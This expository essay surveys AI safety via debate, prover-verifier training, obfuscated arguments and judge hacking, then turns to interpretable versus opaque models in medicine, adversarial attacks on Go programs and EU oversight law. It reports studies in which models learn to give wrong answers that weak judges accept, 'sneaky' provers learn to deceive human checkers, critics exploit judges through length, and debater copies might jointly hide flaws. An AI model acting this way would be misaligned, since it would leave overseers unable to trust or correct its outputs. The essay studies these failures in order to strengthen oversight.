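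These results assume that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge can settle the last small disagreement. An argument about a medicine's safety doesn't split into small steps as neatly as a sum does, so in most experiments judges read the whole debate. Supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that judges will still reach the truth.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations really appeared in the story. For comparison, some judges took part in a *consultancy* instead, questioning a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time.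 The judges were people or GPT-4-Turbo:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read these stories get at least about 89 per cent right, so debate made up for nearly all of the disadvantage human judges had from not seeing the text. Making the debaters more persuasive increased the accuracy of model judges, while making consultants more persuasive reduced it. Human judges who chose wrongly after a debate usually did so because the honest debater had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations.

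But these judges lacked only information, which a debater could supply in a verified quotation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also used questions in mathematics, science and logic, where the debaters' only advantage was being better at the subject. Judges again did better with debate than with consultancy, but often no better than when they answered alone. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and hurt the weakest judge, which may have been unable to follow the arguments.

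Consultancy's worse results still matter because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, ordinary use of a chatbot is a kind of consultancy. One model gives an answer, and a person questions it and decides whether to accept it. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, it convinced the judge equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges noticed wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected slightly more right ones.

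### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train the system to write answers that a weaker judge can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained an OpenAI model only to get school mathematics problems right. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People with a 45-second limit per solution took longer to judge them and made more mistakes.

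The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They prompted the larger model to play one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and as a "sneaky" prover, for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as correct. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that it would learn to spot new tricks.

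The researchers wanted two properties that the test with two graphs also has. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means that no sneaky prover of the same type can get a wrong solution accepted. Neural networks achieve both only approximately, but the verifiers became harder to fool from round to round.

People also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the judge. By the end, these solutions were as easy for people to check as the model's original ones and were right much more often. But they were right less often than those of a model trained only for correctness, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. The same training also made the model better at deceiving people, who got worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky solutions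 in a pilot study with some design flaws.

Developers might avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and the other learns to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. The paper reports clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but does not measure how much the translations help people.

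### Results with stronger models

By 2026, researchers could repeat such experiments with models that solved much harder problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which proposed the answers, could solve 62.5 per cent. A second copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the proposed answer.

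Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

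Training tests a judge harder than a single argument does, because it reinforces whatever convinces the judge, including tricks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. When the judge had no critic to help it, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Accuracy stayed close to its peak when a critic was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong.

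That peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when training used the true answers. The difference between the peaks is small. It is more important that accuracy stopped falling, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when the peak has passed. In early runs, however, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think critics would probably learn to exploit the judge without some such restriction.

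Two studies from October 2026 tested debate with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a consultancy left it near 50 per cent. When groups of judges combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

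So debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

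Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters could win by rhetoric. They generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Then they rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim for the judge to fix on. Among 369 people, these tricks moved judgements an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

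Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one model judge, so a typical trick would probably work less well. Tricks may also partly cancel out if both debaters use them. But debate is supposed to favor the truth, and tricks that cancel out don't help it do that. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth helped language models less than it helped human persuaders. The paper suggests that truth's advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

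### A flaw that neither side can find

In the debate about 1,000 numbers, the second program could always find the half that was wrong. A more serious theoretical objection is that a dishonest debater can choose an argument whose flaw nobody, including the debater, can find. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with an example about prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits this claim into 100 smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. Exactly one of them is false. The opponent can use a standard test to show quickly that the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of the claims is false. But if the opponent had a quick way to find the false claim, it could factor the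 number by repeating the search on smaller and smaller ranges, and nobody knows how to factor such a number quickly on an ordinary computer.

If the rules require the opponent to pick one claim to dispute, a random choice will be wrong 99 times out of 100, and the liar will usually win. In this example, the opponent could explain the test for primes instead. In other subjects, a debater might see that a conclusion is wrong but have no short argument to replace the flawed one.

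The proposed repair lets the opponent give a probability for each claim instead of picking one to challenge. The opponent can say that each of the 100 claims has a 99 per cent chance of being true, which is enough to cast doubt on a conclusion that needs all 100. The first debater then has to show that one of these estimates is badly wrong. Proving a true claim only moves its probability from 99 to 100 per cent, so the debater gains almost nothing. The only large error is the estimate for the false claim, and the debater can't exploit it without finding that claim and refuting its own argument.

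This removes the reward for hiding a flaw where neither side can find it. It is less clear how well it would work on arguments with many uncertain claims, where small errors in the estimates can add up to a large error in the conclusion. Human judges would also have to work through long lists of probabilities, which may be harder than reading a debate.

### How large the gap can be

All these methods work only if the judge is good enough to use the help. Kirchner and colleagues got good results when they trained the verifier with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. They warn that different training settings might have fixed both problems.

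*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that debate judges did better as their general ability increased, while the debaters' ability had little effect on the judge's accuracy, presumably because both debaters improved together. This is encouraging for debate, but Elasky and colleagues report that success rates for every method in that study fell as the supervised system grew stronger. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the model learned more quickly to fool a weaker judge, although an extra round of debate made up for this.

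A judge far below the system's level may miss even crude failures. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a training run in which the judge accepted 97 per cent of the wrong answers that a length limit had cut off. Better judges can miss less obvious failures. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied science problems that models solved by shortcuts, such as guessing a number and narrowing the range when the problem was meant to test analysis. Every step of such a solution can be correct, and judges were most likely to overlook the shortcut on problems they could not have solved themselves.

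Researchers could measure all of this only because they already knew the right answers. Nobody has shown that debate works on questions whose answers no person knows, where people can't record how often the judge was right. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such methods outside research.

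Most of the debaters were also models that companies had trained to be honest, and researchers had to instruct them to defend wrong answers. A system that lied for its own reasons might defend them better. Debate also depends on the two sides opposing each other, but they are often copies of one model. If both copies preferred not to mention a flaw, the judge would read a lively debate that never mentioned it.

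## When should a result that nobody can interpret be used, and when discarded?

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and avoids exposing them to hospital infections. A neural network made the best predictions, but the researchers decided not to try it on patients.

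*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes eight of the programs. Each learned from the records of 9,847 hospital patients with pneumonia, then made predictions about 4,352 others, 11 per cent of whom had died. Among the 30 per cent of patients that each program rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 per cent had died. The network had only about 600 weights, but Cooper and colleagues warned that what it had learned was hard to inspect.

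Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one of the other programs learned rules people could read, including the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data because doctors usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk to below average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that had kept them alive.

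The programs had learned to predict which patients would die after receiving the usual hospital care, but hospitals needed to know who would die if treated at home. Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that they were assuming a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Their records covered only hospital patients, so testing the programs on more of these records could not have shown that the assumption was false for patients with asthma.

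The researchers knew how to correct what the network had learned about asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they rejected it because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care that made pneumonia look less dangerous for them. They chose logistic regression instead, which adds up weighted features much as Samuel's checkers program did. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find that weight and change it.

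Caruana, who worked on the original study, and his colleagues gave this account about two decades later. The 1997 paper does not report the asthma rule. Caruana and his colleagues infer that the network had learned it because the simpler program had. This is plausible, since both learned from similar records, but they describe no test of the network.

### How much accuracy did the readable models cost?

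Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a newer kind of readable model. It gives each fact about a patient a score, adds up the scores and converts the total into a probability of death. An average patient's total is about −2.2, which means a 10 per cent risk. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that risk to about 23 per cent or more. Each score has its own graph, so a doctor can check how the model treats temperature without thinking about the rest. The model also has ten scores for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer.

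In this model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the old network had probably learned the same thing about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed because the rule-learning program had no rules about those conditions. If so, the researchers were right to worry about problems in the network that they couldn't see.

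They also gave up less accuracy than the story suggests. The table compares the models by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The first column comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), whose programs predicted severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. The programs trained on 1,601 patients and were tested on 686 others.

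| Model | Dire outcomes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Readable rules | 0.851 | not given |
| Newer readable model | not tested | 0.858 |
| Neural network | 0.863 | about 0.86 |

The network predicted dire outcomes much better than logistic regression did, but logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on only 1,200 patients, so the gap was partly due to something peculiar to one model. The readable rules were not significantly worse than the network, and the newer readable model predicted deaths almost as well as the network did.

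Discarding the network could still have cost money. The 2005 network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, while doctors had sent home only 280. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. The researchers estimated that following the network's advice in emergency departments could save the United States about $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 had stayed in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home.

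### Drugs and radio chips

Medicine has often accepted treatments that nobody could explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, chemicals involved in pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have used lithium to treat mania since John Cade reported his results in 1949, and researchers still disagree about how it works.

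The philosopher Alex John London uses both drugs as examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so doctors should care more about whether a treatment has passed careful tests than whether anyone can explain it. He thinks it would be odd to hold a computer program to a stricter standard.

A good explanation can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But in 1991, Echt and colleagues reported a randomised trial of two such drugs in which 63 of the 755 patients who took them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

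Thalidomide shows the opposite mistake, relying on experience with the wrong people. A German company began selling it in 1957 as a sedative that seemed remarkably safe, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and the company withdrew it in 1961. American regulators later approved it for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, with strict measures to prevent its use in pregnancy. Regulators had thus rejected the drug for one group and accepted it for others before researchers identified, in 2010, the protein through which it causes birth defects.

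Engineers have more freedom to use designs they don't understand, because they can measure each one first. Wireless chips contain small metal structures that guide and combine high-frequency signals, and designers usually base these structures on a few familiar shapes. In *Deep-Learning Enabled Generalized Inverse Design* (2024), Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras let a computer use almost any pattern of metal. Even a grid of 25 by 25 squares, each with or without metal, allows about 10¹⁸⁸ patterns.

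Calculating each pattern's electromagnetic behaviour from the laws of physics takes too long when there are so many patterns to search. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict that behaviour quickly. A search program then used the predictions to find, within minutes, patterns with the properties they wanted. Many look like random blotches, and Sengupta said in Princeton's announcement that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

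His team made and measured some of the chips, so nobody had to trust the network's predictions about those. He warned that the method still produces designs that fail and need human correction. A failed prototype wastes money, but the engineers can throw it away before anyone depends on it. The physics is well understood, but people lack a simple explanation of why one blotchy pattern works better than another.

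People can also check a machine-checked proof before they rely on it. The pneumonia network makes a new prediction for each patient, and the hospital has to act before finding out whether the prediction was right. If the hospital admits the patient, it never finds out what would have happened if the patient had gone home.

A randomised trial could have measured whether the network helped patients, as trials do for drugs. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues suggested giving a prediction program to some doctors and not to others, then comparing how their patients did. Nobody would have had to understand the program, but some patients might have died before the trial exposed a fault. Reading a model first takes little effort and can reveal some faults before any patient is exposed to them.

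### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people accept opaque models far too easily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She limits the claim mainly to data whose features already mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure. On such data, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. The pneumonia results support this.

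Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin compares it with these rules, which a program learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

```
if aged 18–20 and male: predict arrest within two years
else if aged 21–23 with 2–3 earlier offences: predict arrest
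else if more than three earlier offences: predict arrest
else: predict no arrest
```

The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can also see that they leave out the seriousness of the current crime, and so knows to consider it separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A long questionnaire also makes typing errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, about 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

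COMPAS is a slightly awkward example, because it is opaque mostly for commercial reasons. Rudin says it would apparently be readable if the company published it. Her comparison shows that courts may be using a needlessly secret tool, but not that four lines can replace a large neural network.

She also rejects the compromise of keeping an opaque model and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation matches the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and users can't tell when. Even an explanation that matches every output can misrepresent how the model works. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record, both correlated with race. An explanation that refers to race may predict the model's outputs quite well, although the model never uses race.

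Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task, which would at least force them to try building one. She accepts that some fields might need a fully opaque model, but says she has never found such a case in her work on medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, also doubts that a high-stakes decision ever needs an opaque model, and treats mistakes in online advertising or handwriting recognition as less serious.

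Her proposal doesn't cover cases where the opaque model is clearly better, such as Go, which no readable program plays as well as the best neural networks. Her 2018 paper describes ways to build readable steps into networks that recognise images, but a program that compares part of a photograph with a stored example is still much harder to follow than four rules.

### Can reliability replace understanding?

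Durán and Formanek defend the use of opaque results in *Grounds for trust*. They accept that people cannot follow every step of a large computer simulation, but argue that people don't need to. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is a version of the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis, though they can't explain how the retina works.

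People still need reasons to think a process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four sources. Developers can check that the code solves its equations correctly and compare its results with the world. They can test whether the results stay much the same under different assumptions. They can look at how well similar methods have worked before, and ask experts whether the method and its results make sense. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the theory from simulations to other scientific algorithms, particularly in machine learning.

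The pneumonia network is a hard test for this view because it would have done well on several of these checks. It predicted deaths accurately among new patients. Seven other methods had error rates within one percentage point of its own, but they didn't confirm its results independently because they had all learned from records of the same kind of care. Experts used their own knowledge to spot the problem, but they needed a readable rule to do so.

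A reliabilist can answer that nobody had shown the network to be reliable at the task that mattered. It reliably predicted deaths under usual care, but nobody had tested what happened when hospitals acted on its advice. This answer is correct, and it fits London's view that people should use a system only for what it has been tested to do. But it also means that reliability is harder to establish than a high score on new data suggests, because someone has to notice that the test differs from the task.

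Supporters of reliability can also point out that people can read a model without knowing why its patterns occur. In the newer pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might affect how soon people get care and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they also say the second jump may be an accident of the model. Someone who can see the graph still has to find out which explanation is right, and people easily invent explanations for meaningless patterns.

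Even correcting the asthma score requires knowledge that the model doesn't contain. An expert can set the score to zero or make it positive, but the records cannot show exactly how dangerous it is to send patients with asthma home. Larger models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues built another model to predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 scores, too many for an expert to examine carefully. They show doctors only the scores that matter most for each patient.

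Rudin replies that evidence of a model's reliability can be wrong. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed people air-quality estimates from a company's private model. She reports that it rated the air as good when other models rated it dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Perhaps the model had been trained on too little data from wildfires, but outsiders couldn't inspect it to find out. Rudin adds that companies often profit from such models without suffering the consequences when the models are wrong, which gives them less reason to look for faults.

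The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. London and Durán have no reason to insist on an opaque model when a readable one is just as accurate, and Rudin allows that an opaque model might be necessary when nothing else works. They mostly disagree about how often only an opaque model works, and how much testing should make up for the missing explanation.

### A decision rule

Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses 999, and not using the system gains and loses nothing. If the system is wrong with probability p, the average gain per case is:

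```
(1 − p) × 1 − p × 999 = 1 − 1000p
```

Suppose using a result brings a gain of 1 if it is right and a loss of 999 if it is wrong. Using it is worthwhile on average only if the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the loss is 99, an error rate below 1 in 100 is enough. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, so recommendations can meet a much lower standard than decisions to send somebody home with pneumonia, even if both come from the same kind of network.

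The formula has no term for understanding, but people have to estimate p, usually by testing. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting 3,000 answers right in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. So after about 3,000 trials without an error, people can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they see one error, they need about 4,750 trials in total for the same confidence.

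Most tests of medical programs are smaller than this. Among the 394 patients whom the 2005 network would have sent home, 1.3 per cent had a dire outcome, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.4 per cent. If one dire outcome at home cancels out the good of 99 correct decisions, the network would be well worth using at the low end of that range and clearly harmful at the high end.

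A hospital also can't choose to do nothing, because the patient has to go somewhere. It should compare the system with the doctors who would otherwise decide. If the doctors are wrong once in 500 cases and the system once in 800, the system is better even though it fails the 1-in-1,000 standard. A program that people can read might be better than both.

All these figures depend on future cases resembling the trials. Suppose a system is always wrong about patients with a condition that affects one in 10,000, and right about everyone else. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 trials will include none of these patients. The system will usually pass the test, and using it is worthwhile on average because its error rate is only 1 in 10,000. But at a specialist clinic where one patient in 50 has the condition, it would lose an average of 19 per case. Someone who understood the system might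 foresee this, but nobody could predict it from the test result alone.

### When an opponent chooses the cases

Go programs show how badly the assumption can fail. KataGo plays far better than any human. A person who judged it by thousands of ordinary games against people would conclude that it almost never loses to them, but those games don't show how well it does against an opponent who plays in unusual ways.

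*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes a program that learned to beat KataGo by surrounding one of its groups with a ring of stones. The researchers trained the program against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. It won by leading KataGo into positions that rarely arise in normal games, where KataGo made mistakes that a decent amateur would notice, rather than by playing Go well in general.

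At the odds above, someone who bet on KataGo against this opponent would lose about 969 per game on average. KataGo's earlier victories came from a different set of games, so a million more games of that kind would not have made the estimate any more relevant to this opponent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the first, KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. This helped against the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 91 per cent of games. The second defence trained the program through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a new attacker still won 81 per cent of games. The third replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in how the usual type processes the board, and an attacker won 78 per cent of games.

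Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The programs had learned to resist particular examples but not the general lesson, which people can state in one sentence. This supports Rudin's worry about repairing a model that nobody can read. But the researchers found the weakness by training an opponent, and nobody had discovered it by looking inside the network. Searching for failures was more useful here than the available methods of explanation, and it can show that a system is unsafe to rely on even when no one understands why.

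Ordinary trials are more informative for a hospital treating pneumonia than for someone who faces a determined opponent, because most patients are not trying to deceive the system. A bank that screens for fraud is in KataGo's position, because criminals can keep trying until something works. Debate between AI systems has the same problem, since each debater looks for arguments that will fool the judge. In such cases, people should discard a system that has passed only ordinary tests, or restrict it to decisions they can reverse.

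### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't ban opaque systems from important decisions, but Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring and the triage of emergency patients, and would probably cover a program that decides who goes home with pneumonia.

The people in charge must be able to understand a system's relevant abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide against using the system, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article requires providers to help users stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

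These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

To interpret an output correctly, a doctor has to know that "low risk" means low risk under usual hospital care. The doctor doesn't need an explanation of every weight, and Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate. Knowing when to override an output is harder. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a doctor overrides it at random, 999 of every 1,000 overrides will replace a right answer. Being able to override an output helps only if the doctor has information that the system lacks or has used badly, such as the fact that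 asthma patients did well because of intensive care.

People affected by a decision have separate rights under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice considered these rights in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

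The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

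Even if nobody can interpret a model, an agency can change a person's data and run the model again to see how the result changes. Rudin argued in 2018 that explanations of this kind, such as "you would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt", are generally not enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that alters the result may be easy for one person and impossible for another, and it doesn't show whether the model ignored something important. The ruling also requires the agency to explain the principles it actually applied, but it doesn't settle how an agency could do this for a neural network that its own engineers can't interpret.
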